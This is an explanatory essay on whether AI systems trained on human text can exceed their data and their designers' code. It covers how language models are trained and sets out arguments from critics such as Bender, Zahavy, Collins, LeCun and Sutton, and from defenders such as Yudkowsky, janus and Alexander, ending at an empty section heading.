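# Whether AI systems trained on human text are limited by their data and their designers' code

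## How language models are made: what people write and what training finds

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi run on large language models. To make one, developers collect trillions of words of text, much of it human writing from the web, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until it predicts that text well. They do not write out the knowledge that the program uses.

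People who doubt how far such systems can go often point to this origin and make three separate claims. The first is that a system that learns by copying people cannot do better than the people it copies. The second is that a system trained on the internet cannot go beyond what the internet contains. The third is that a computer program can do only what its designers' code allows. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, because each concerns a different part of the system.

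### Predicting the next token

Developers begin with a large collection of text, most of it copied from web pages and then filtered. A small program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts, which are usually words or parts of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six openly released models, the largest five of which have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. The team built that vocabulary by running a standard algorithm on about 25 gigabytes of sample text. The algorithm repeatedly merges character strings that often occur together.

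The model is a long calculation. Tokens enter as lists of numbers, and the program combines them, layer after layer, with other numbers called weights. This produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, using the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again.

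Before training, the weights are random numbers and the predictions are worthless. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, needs nobody to label the right answers, because the collected text already supplies them: the right answer at each position is the token that came next. The training code measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving that token a low probability:

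L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

Here T is the number of positions in the batch of text, and the sum runs over all of them. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 1 bit at 0.5, 2 bits at 0.25, and about 10 bits at 0.001, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty.

The formula has no term for truth, skill or usefulness. A model lowers its loss by giving high probability to whatever the author wrote next, including mistakes. Much of the intuition behind the claim about imitation comes from this.

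A method called gradient descent lowers the loss. For each weight, the training code works out a slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Then it moves the weight a short way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a slope of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.004. Training adjusts every weight at the same time, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. One step barely changes any prediction, but over many steps the probability of 0.25 in the example may rise to 0.5, which reduces the loss on that token from 2 bits to 1.

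Pre-training uses very large amounts of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pre-trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also trains extra modules to predict tokens further ahead than the next one, so "next-token prediction" is a slight simplification for some current systems. Developers call the model produced by pre-training a base model.

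### Temperature

One more number affects what a finished model writes, and a user or developer can change it without any training. The software divides every score by a setting called the temperature before it applies softmax. Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example shows the effect:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
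| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the likeliest token, which can work like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training text. High temperatures push it towards choosing tokens regardless of their probability. Neither extreme gives good prose. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, always taking the top choice yields generic and repetitive text. Sampling at the unaltered probabilities sometimes produces an odd token, because the many unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable share. Two people using different sampling settings can therefore get work of different quality from identical weights, which matters for any comparison between a model and its authors.

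### Post-training and the surrounding software

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pre-training, using examples, preferences and rewards.

Training on examples uses the same loss as before, on a collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference training, people usually compare two responses, accepting one and rejecting the other. Training then shifts the model towards the accepted kind. Both methods depend on human judgement of what makes a good answer.

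Rewards can also come from a verifier, which is an automatic check such as a unit test or a proof checker. The model attempts a task, the verifier determines whether the attempt succeeded, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team built such tasks for programming from real changes that developers had made to software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each task consists of the software before the change, a description of what to do, and hidden tests. The team accepted a task only if the tests failed on the original code and passed with the known fix applied. About 64,000 tasks met this condition, and the team trained on the 38,000 that it rated high quality. The model never sees the human fix. Its reward depends on whether its own code passes the tests, so a solution that passes gets the same reward even if it is unlike anything the original programmer would have written.

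Large developers now combine these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company trains a separate expert model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, first on examples and then with rewards. The company then trains a single model to match the experts' outputs, a technique called distillation.

The public uses the weights through software that places a system prompt, a text of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes a statement that Claude does not provide information that could be used to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This statement is ordinary English that forms part of the input for the model's predictions, and it does not block anything the way a line of program code would.

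LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* notes that deployed models also search the web, run calculations and call other programs. These tools can improve performance considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open model released in July 2026, scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them, according to its model card. The claim that a system "only knows what was on the internet when it was trained" may therefore be wrong about a deployed product, even if it fairly describes the model's weights.

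### Written code and learned weights

People choose the data and write the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the training code, the rules for rewards and the surrounding software. Training finds the weights. The relative sizes of the written part and the learned part are easiest to see in a very small model.

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete language model in 200 lines of Python that needs no outside libraries. The code covers the data set, the tokenizer, the calculation of slopes, the network, the training loop and the generation of new text. The data are 32,000 first names, and the tokens are the 26 letters plus one marker for where a name begins. According to The Daily Compress, in *microgpt* (2026), the model has 4,192 weights and trains for 1,000 steps on one name each, and its loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. These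 losses use natural logarithms, so guessing at random among 27 tokens gives a loss of log 27, or about 3.3. The program therefore goes from giving the right letter about 1 chance in 27 to giving it roughly 1 in 11. That is enough for it to produce plausible new names, although Karpathy did not write into the code which letters tend to follow which.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly 670 million times as many as microgpt. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, because in most layers a selection mechanism picks 16 of 896 blocks of weights, called experts. The code grows far less than the number of weights. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Karpathy project that implements a whole ChatGPT-style system, including the web page, in around 8,000 lines, 40 times the length of microgpt. Commercial code is surely longer. Karpathy says of what microgpt leaves out that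 "everything else is just efficiency". That seems right for pre-training, but the file contains no post-training and no tools, which account for a good deal of what a 2026 product can do.

*K2-Horizon* lets outsiders compare what people wrote with what training found, because the team released nearly everything, including 17 code repositories, 21.6 terabytes of training data and, for the largest model, 758 gigabytes of final weights, stored at two bytes per number. An engineer can read the code, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what a particular group of weights does.

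Such experiments sometimes reveal mechanisms that no designer had in mind. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers at Anthropic studied the way Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line along a spiral in a six-dimensional space, and it compares quantities by rotating such spirals. The post uses this case to argue against calling a model "just" a next-token predictor. It argues that training for prediction shaped the weights but doesn't describe the mechanisms that resulted, just as natural selection for reproduction doesn't describe what happens in a person doing arithmetic. This is a good reason not to infer what a model must be doing inside from how it was trained. But because predicting line breaks is a modest achievement, the case doesn't show how capable such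 mechanisms are.

Sometimes training gives a model habits that its designers did not want. In an early batch of the K2 Team's coding examples, the project files were always in a folder called /workspace. The team had focused on varying the tasks and overlooked the folder. In later tests with the files elsewhere, the model still looked for /workspace. Tasks that did not name the folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. The habit did not come from a rule that the team had written and could delete, so the team dealt with it by training the model on examples with varied folders.

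### Training beyond internet text

By 2026, even pre-training can involve far more than web text. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens each, and roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's training text were synthetic, meaning a model or program produced them. Two models from other developers wrote solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, most of which a program had produced. One of the two also generated 259 million programming tasks. The team did not check most of this material because it reasoned that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid working, which strict filtering would discard.

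How much synthetic text reduces reliance on human writing depends on where its content comes from. A model that rephrases a web page, or solves a problem using methods it learned from textbooks, passes on what people wrote. Other content is computed by running a program, so it has no human author in the same sense. For example, the K2 Team added questions to its higher-quality web pages, such as how many times the letter g occurs, and used a program to compute the exact answers. Similarly, whether code passes a hidden test is determined by running it, regardless of what people have written on the subject.

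The team also argues that training examples can exceed the unaided abilities of the model that generates them. For coding tasks that this teacher model had failed, the team added an advisor that could see the reference solution and the hidden tests, and that inserted hints into the teacher's reasoning without revealing the answer. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 54% to 73%. The resulting examples go beyond what the teacher managed alone, but the extra information came from the solution and the tests, so this is not evidence that a model can improve using only its own writing.

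### What "exceeding the data" can mean

Suppose a thousand people post their answers to a 100-question exam, and a developer trains a model on the posts. The average person got 60 right and the best got 85.

If the model scores 70, it has beaten the average author. This is the weakest sense of "exceeding the data", and it is consistent with all three claims, because a model that copied only the better candidates would also beat the average.

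If the model scores 90, it has beaten the best author, which contradicts the plain form of the claim about imitation. But all 90 answers may already be in the posts, because different people know different things and a model can draw on all of them. In that case, the claim about data would still hold.

If the model correctly answers a question that all thousand people got wrong, it has produced something no author knew. This is the reading that counts against the claim that models are limited by their data. It is separate from the other readings because a model could do this once and still score 50 overall.

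The kind of system that achieved the result also matters. The claim about imitation fits a base model best, because a base model has only learned to predict human text. If a model also trained on rewards, or looked things up during the test, its success shows little about what imitation alone can achieve. The claim about code covers every system, from microgpt to Kimi K3, and exam scores do not settle it, because the answer depends on what "allows" means. Karpathy's 200 lines allow the 4,192 weights to take any values, and he chose none of the values that training produced.

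## The case that imitating human text sets a ceiling

Researchers who think that imitating human text sets a ceiling give two different reasons. Some believe that text leaves out something people have, such as a body or a place among colleagues, and that more text will not supply it. Others accept text as a source of knowledge but believe that a system also needs feedback on whether its output is any good. Large developers already train their models with such feedback, using verifiers and rewards. Those models have at least partly escaped the ceiling if feedback is all that imitation lacks, but they may not have if the problem is text itself.

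### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender made the best-known case against text as training material in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), written with Alexander Koller. They separate form, the words on the page, from meaning, the link between those words and what someone is using them to communicate. They imagine two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages along an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has no useful reply.

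Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues extended the point to large language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to treating fluent language as the work of a mind. Bender kept to this position in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

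The argument is that meaning connects words to something outside them, so no learner can work out that connection from text alone. This conclusion is about understanding. Only the octopus's failure extends it to performance, by suggesting that a system that hasn't learned meaning will break down when a situation differs from those in its text.

Unlike the octopus, which overheard two people, a language model trains on trillions of words, including many about bears, sticks and improvised weapons. A current chatbot can answer the islander's question. Bender can accept this, since people wrote those words. But then the ceiling is whatever humanity as a whole has described, which is much higher than the image of a parrot suggests.

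Bender and Koller's argument is about models that learn from text alone. They grant that computer code with unit tests gives a learner partial access to what the code means, because a test links a program with its result. Their argument therefore only partly applies to the K2 Team's coding models, which learned from hidden tests. No test score could refute their conclusion about understanding, because it follows from a definition of meaning. Their prediction about performance would be wrong if a text-only model reliably handled physical situations unlike any that people have described.

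### Einstein and the missing error

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind makes a more specific argument, about scientific invention. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in sorting inference into three kinds, which Peirce explained with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. If all the beans in the bag are white and a handful came from the bag, then the handful is white. Induction infers the rule from cases, so someone who draws many handfuls and finds only white beans may conclude that the whole bag is white. Abduction proposes an explanation for a fact, as when someone finds white beans on the table and guesses that they came from the bag.

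Zahavy believes that language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction. He accepts that they can also do everyday abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. But he thinks they cannot invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A learning system improves by reducing its prediction error, and when Einstein began in 1907, there was almost no error to reduce. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system built to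 fit the data would have had good reason to keep Newton's theory and add the planet. The measurement of starlight bending around the Sun that supported Einstein's theory came years after he had finished it.

Zahavy therefore argues that Einstein did not reach his theory by induction, and that he could not have deduced his starting assumptions, because deduction needs assumptions to start from. Einstein got them by imagining physical sensations. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. A physicist inside a box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. From this Einstein proposed the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of such a step because they have no sensations to draw on.

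Zahavy thinks that a modern AI system could plausibly derive the whole of general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He also thinks it could find errors like the one Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, when they came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to match Newton's law for weak gravity. That mistake delayed the theory by two years. To help AI systems form assumptions like Einstein's themselves, Zahavy proposes a simulated world that obeys consistent physics and lets the system intervene, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable.

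He applies his conclusion well beyond base models. He includes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by generating variants and scoring them, because it needs a score to guide it, which Einstein didn't have. He doesn't think recent proofs by AI systems count for much against his conclusion either, as long as they start from axioms that people chose.

The history supports Zahavy's argument less than it first seems to. Einstein had a conflict between two theories to react to. Newton's gravity acted instantly across empty space, while Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism worked through fields. Zahavy acknowledges this conflict and thinks an AI system could spot such a contradiction in the scientific literature. A language model's error is in predicting what people wrote, and physicists of the time wrote a lot about this conflict. Low error in predicting the planets'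 motion therefore doesn't show that a language model would have had nothing to learn from.

The step probably doesn't require a body either. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, points out that bodily experience may be one route to a new hypothesis but not the only one. He describes a model working from a scientific figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer draws only a limited conclusion from this, because a single case can refute the claim that models can never take this step but can't show how often they succeed. Zahavy could also answer that recognising one known structure in another is easier than inventing a principle.

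Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 he explained the radiation of hot objects by proposing that energy comes in amounts proportional to frequency, E = hν, without needing to imagine any bodily sensation. Planck did have measurements that the existing theory could not fit, so his case counters Zahavy's point about bodily sensation but not the point about missing errors. Balani and Panda do not think language models can make the jump either. They argue that being wrong must carry some physical penalty for a system before it will revise its ideas, and that a model with fixed weights faces none.

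Experiments have so far tested only the easier part of the question. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks the jump into four steps and tests the first two, which are dropping the usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and then finding a correct one. Several models could do both. But they did not have to find the constraints themselves, as Einstein did, because the researchers supplied them.

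A model trained only on text from before 1907 would refute Zahavy if it proposed the equivalence principle, and researchers have begun to build models with such cut-offs. Evidence from current models is hard to interpret because, as Mossel notes in *The Refutability Gap*, outsiders cannot search the training data to check whether an apparently new idea was already there.

### What experts have not written down

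The sociologist Harry Collins spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, and he thinks text leaves out the conversations experts have with each other. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new science starts as talk within small groups and is published only after the group has mostly agreed.

One of their examples is an early type of gas laser. Physicists who built it from the circuit diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the group's practice of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which was essential, though many of those who did it may not have known why. The written explanation came later. A language model trained only on the text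 published at the time would have learned the circuit diagram but not how to mount the capacitor.

Judgements about what to ignore spread in the same way. Collins sent several physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They chose not to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and the style seemed wrong to them. A model could imitate some of this by giving low weight to rare ideas, but it would then also give low weight to important new ideas, which are all rare at first.

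Collins takes the argument further in a 2026 article, *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He argues that a language belongs to the group that speaks it and that no individual controls how it develops. Scientists who meet an unforeseen problem have to find words for it together. A model that learns from the written record gets those words only after the group has settled on them.

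He accepts that computers can discover things that people cannot in what he calls a closed space, where people have already agreed on the objects and the rules. He puts chess, mathematics and protein folding in this category. But he thinks that deciding what counts as data in the first place is a different kind of work, which requires membership of the group.

Collins and Thorne tested part of this with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, hoping for the one with a car. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In April 2025 the researchers gave 20 language models a version in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 recommended switching. None considered that a survivor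 might prefer the goat, but all ten people whose answers the researchers kept did.

The comparison was uneven. The researchers had just explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the human participants, which hints that the new version contains a twist. They also discarded four of the 14 human replies, including two that were just "yes" or "no" and showed no more thought about goats than the models' answers did. The models tested are now a year and a half old.

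Collins and Thorne expect later models to solve the puzzle, because people will have discussed it online by then or developers will have added the answer by hand. A correct answer now would therefore not show whether a model had worked it out for itself. One result in their paper is harder to explain this way. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still recommended switching in a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, where anyone could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion of the example or to human correction. But Collins then made up a version in which the doors are solid and the goats defecate on their way in. ChatGPT answered that one perfectly too, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how.

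The most direct reply to Collins is that experts could remove his obstacle by letting models into their meetings. Collins and Thorne concede that a system able to follow speech might learn as Collins did, although they think it would first need a broad apprenticeship in physics. They also worry that developers could not control what a model picked up from unrestricted speech. Their ceiling therefore comes from how people now use language models, not from learning from language as such. New, unpublished puzzles would test the weaker part of their case. A test of the stronger part would be whether a group of scientists adopts a concept that an AI system introduced to describe a problem they were still arguing about.

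### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, thinks text captures too little of the world. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is meant to build an internal picture of its surroundings and predict how they will change, whereas a language model predicts the next word. LeCun left Meta to develop such "world models" at his own company, AMI (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He therefore has a commercial interest in the question, as do the companies that sell language models.

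He supports his view with a calculation, which Kiến Thức reports in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes per second, for a total of roughly 100 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in more data than the model, mostly about how objects move and what happens when the child touches them.

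However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of vision mostly repeats the second before, while a physics textbook summarizes centuries of observation in a few megabytes. Children who are blind from birth receive none of the 100 terabytes of visual data in LeCun's calculation and still develop human intelligence. They do hear, touch and move things, so their example weakens his calculation more than it weakens the general idea that people learn from contact with the world.

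LeCun's objection fits text-only models best. Some current products, such as ChatGPT, also train on images, so for those he has to argue that both the training data and the way of learning are wrong. A model would prove him wrong if, without training on video or robot data, it learned unfamiliar physical tasks as quickly as a small child.

Achieving human-like intelligence is also different from exceeding the training data. A system could be worse than a toddler at predicting which way a stack of blocks will fall and still prove a theorem that no author in its data had proved. In a stronger claim, quoted in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that a language model has a gigantic memory and ability to retrieve but does not invent new solutions. Recent proofs by AI systems count far more against that claim than against the one about human-like intelligence.

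### Sutton on discovery

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, has a different complaint. In a 2026 speech he described discovery as a process of variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, finds out which work, and keeps those for further use. He finds the same process in evolution and in the scientific method. According to *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* in The Decoder, he thinks generative AI has the variation but lacks the evaluation. When its output is good, that is usually because of the material it learned from. It may also produce something new, but it can't tell whether the new thing is good, so a valuable idea is lost.

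Sutton limits this to what he calls "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that do not evaluate their own output while they run. The systems he considers capable of true discovery include AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a program can check each step, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run the code it writes to check whether it works. Claude Code is built on a language model, so Sutton's ceiling applies to a model that only writes an answer, but not to the same model once it can test its work. The K2 Team's training on programming tasks also has all three of his steps.

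Sutton also counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a discoverer, though it fits less easily than his other examples. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects that Sutton can separate AlphaFold from language models only by defining language models too narrowly. AlphaFold learned largely from protein structures that experimenters had already determined, much as a language model learns from existing text, and it does not test a prediction against a real protein before giving it. It does estimate how reliable each part of its prediction is, but developers can get similar estimates from language models, so it is not clear why only AlphaFold counts as a discoverer. If Sutton defines language models as having no search, tests or rewards, his conclusion is nearly true by definition, and it describes few of the leading systems of 2026.

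The remaining claim is about base models, and experiments could settle it. If a base model produced a thousand new hypotheses and ranked them without tests, tools or human help, and later experiments mostly confirmed the ranking, the model would have supplied the evaluation that Sutton says it lacks. A base model might be able to do this, because its training data includes many reviews, marked essays and bug reports from which it could learn to judge.

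### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, answer that last possibility by arguing that judgement learned from people brings its own limit. An expert who marks a cake recipe after reading it is predicting how the cake will turn out, while someone who eats the cake can report how it did turn out. A system that trains on the expert's marks cannot discover a recipe that the expert would wrongly reject. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling", and it applies to preference training as much as to pre-training.

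They also argue that developers will soon have used most of the best human text, and that the most valuable new insights cannot be in it because nobody has had them yet. They suggest that a system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To overturn a mistaken theory, it would have to make predictions, act, and observe the results. They therefore want AI systems that learn continuously over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects on the world. One of their early examples, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

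Sutton was more hostile to language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Richard Sutton*. He argued that language models imitate people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. They can predict what a person would say, he said, but not what will happen. He also argued that intelligence requires a goal, because only a goal makes one action better than another. In his view, predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. He concluded that a language model has no ground truth, meaning no standard that makes one answer right and another wrong.

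That is too strong if "right" means matching the text, as it does in pre-training, but fair if it means true or useful. Sutton's point about what happens after release is stronger. A person who gets a surprising reply may think differently from then on, but a released model's weights normally don't change. Patel answered that models do adapt within a task, for instance by trying another approach to a problem when one fails. They do, but this changes only the text the model is working from, and the change doesn't carry over to its next conversation.

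Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a system a good starting point. A model that has learned from human text will sometimes solve a hard problem, and rewards can then strengthen whatever worked. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, while a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. The Olympiad result therefore does not show that the same method will work in a field like medicine, where no program can check an answer in seconds.

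Sutton can reject language models as a foundation and still count Claude Code as a true discoverer because, as he told Patel, starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle. His objection comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he wrote that researchers who build human knowledge into their systems do well for a time, but more general methods that make better use of growing computing power then overtake them. He expects the same to happen to language models. In a June 2025 lecture, which the National University of Singapore describes in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called them a "momentary fixation".

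This is a forecast about which approach will win, and it could be wrong even if everything he says about imitation is right. In the same lecture he said that most reinforcement-learning methods still cannot learn continuously, and that superintelligent systems of the kind he has in mind are several decades away. The forecast would look wrong if systems that begin with human text kept improving in fields where results can't be checked automatically, while systems that begin with experience alone failed to catch up. AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, overtook AlphaGo, but outside games and similarly well-defined tasks, no system that started without human data has yet matched the range of a language model.

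## The case that predicting text demands more than its authors could do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that writing a text and predicting it are different tasks, and that prediction can be much harder. He was disputing the claim that imitation sets a ceiling, which assumes that a model needs no more ability to predict a text perfectly than people needed to write it. His argument is about what pre-training requires of "GPTs", by which he means models like those behind ChatGPT.

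### Multiplying and factoring

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. A line might read "8051 = 83 × 97". Its author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model reads from left to right, so it sees 8051 first and has to predict what comes next. To predict 83 with certainty, it has to factor 8051.

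The loss shows what this ability is worth. Suppose that each number is a single token, and that the model has gathered from earlier lines that both factors are two-digit primes. There are 21 of those. A model that gives each of them the same probability pays a penalty of log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, for the first factor. A model that can factor pays almost nothing. It might notice that 8051 is 49 less than 8100, which gives

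8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

If the author had written "83 × 97 = 8051" instead, the model, like the author, would only have needed to multiply. The task is hard only because the text gives the product before the factors, which the author already knew.

The gap is much wider for larger primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short string that is easy to compute but is designed to be infeasible to reverse. A page listing hashes, each followed by its original text, would be easy to produce, but predicting each text from the hash before it would be practically impossible.

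Yudkowsky does not expect a language model to factor large numbers successfully. He uses cases like this to show that no law limits a predictor to the author's intelligence. A model that matched its authors in every respect could still lower its loss by getting better.

### When the world decides the next word

Reports of events are more common than lists of primes. Scientists write the results section of a paper by running the experiment and recording what happened. To predict that section, a model that has read only the description of the experiment has to work out what would happen. Similarly, a reporter can write down an election result that no expert foresaw. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general point that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

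Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of AI. A hospital report describes a patient who becomes confused and starts to tremble, then says that the level of ammonia in the patient's blood is either "elevated" or "normal". The doctor gets that word from a test result, but the model has to infer it from the patient's condition. If the model considers the two words equally likely, its loss on that word is 1 bit. If it gives the right word a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.15 bits.

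A model could also do well here without much medical knowledge. Doctors tend to mention a test when its result explains something, so "elevated" is a good guess based only on how doctors write. Success would be evidence of medical knowledge only if the model could also identify similar patients whose levels were normal.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on the blog AGI Friday, changes the example so that the people writing the text lack the knowledge themselves. Doctors record cases of a new disease they do not understand, noting, for example, that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that becomes good at predicting the later course of each case has in effect formed a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

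This would be the third kind of "exceeding the data", in which a model answers a question that every author would have got wrong. But the theory would still come from the text, because the records contained the pattern even though nobody had noticed it. If the doctors had never asked about bats, the model could not have learned that bats mattered. The argument therefore challenges the claim about imitation more than the claim about data. The model would still be limited to what someone could work out from everything the authors wrote, though that is a much higher limit than what the authors understood.

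### The training task and the trained model

In a later review of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter accused him of defending the modest claim that pre-training sets a prediction task, while using the title and last line to advertise the bolder claim that the resulting models *are* predictors and not imitators or simulators. A training task doesn't determine what kind of system it produces, because different internal methods can achieve the same loss.

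In a 2022 account of language models as "simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus compares a model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how any situation develops, but they are not a planet or a person. Similarly, the model contains rules for how text develops, and running it can produce characters that are distinct from the model, such as a smuggler planning a route, a doctor giving advice, or two people who want opposite things. A model that can play a brilliant chemist can also play an incompetent one, so a character's ability can be anywhere below the model's own.

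On this account, the upper limit on what a model can learn is the structure of the world that all its training text together implies, rather than the best author in that text. Janus concedes that extracting this structure may be hard. The account may also explain why early language models could seem stupid. Janus describes a user who got the correct answer after telling a model to simulate a super-intelligent version of itself. Without that instruction, the model had been continuing a text in which a good answer was only one possibility.

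Yudkowsky disagrees with janus about which part of a model's work is hardest. If a model were mainly an ability to be anyone, plus a simple method for choosing whom to be, its thinking might resemble that of the people it plays. Yudkowsky thinks it is harder to work out who is speaking and what that person is thinking. People don't predict how a flint axe will chip by behaving like flint. He therefore expects models to think in ways very unlike people. The two accounts conflict less than his last line suggests, since a system could predict one token at a time and still produce something like a simulation when software feeds the chosen tokens back to it thousands of times.

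Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, avoids choosing between such labels by separating levels of description. He compares training with both natural selection and the way a brain learns. Genes couldn't store a whole language or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn such things from experience. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains do this largely by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. A child learns addition partly because adding is the only reliable way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum isn't thinking about the teacher's next word.

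Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. He concludes that we can't distinguish models from people by saying "it only predicts the next token", because people are also predictors at that level of description, and perhaps neither is a predictor at the level of actual thinking.

He calls the analogy close but not exact, and it depends on a theory of the brain that scientists have not settled. One difference is that a child's actions change what the child senses next, and Sutton bases his objection to learning from text on this difference. Even if the analogy holds, only testing a particular model can show how well it reasons.

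### People and models as readers

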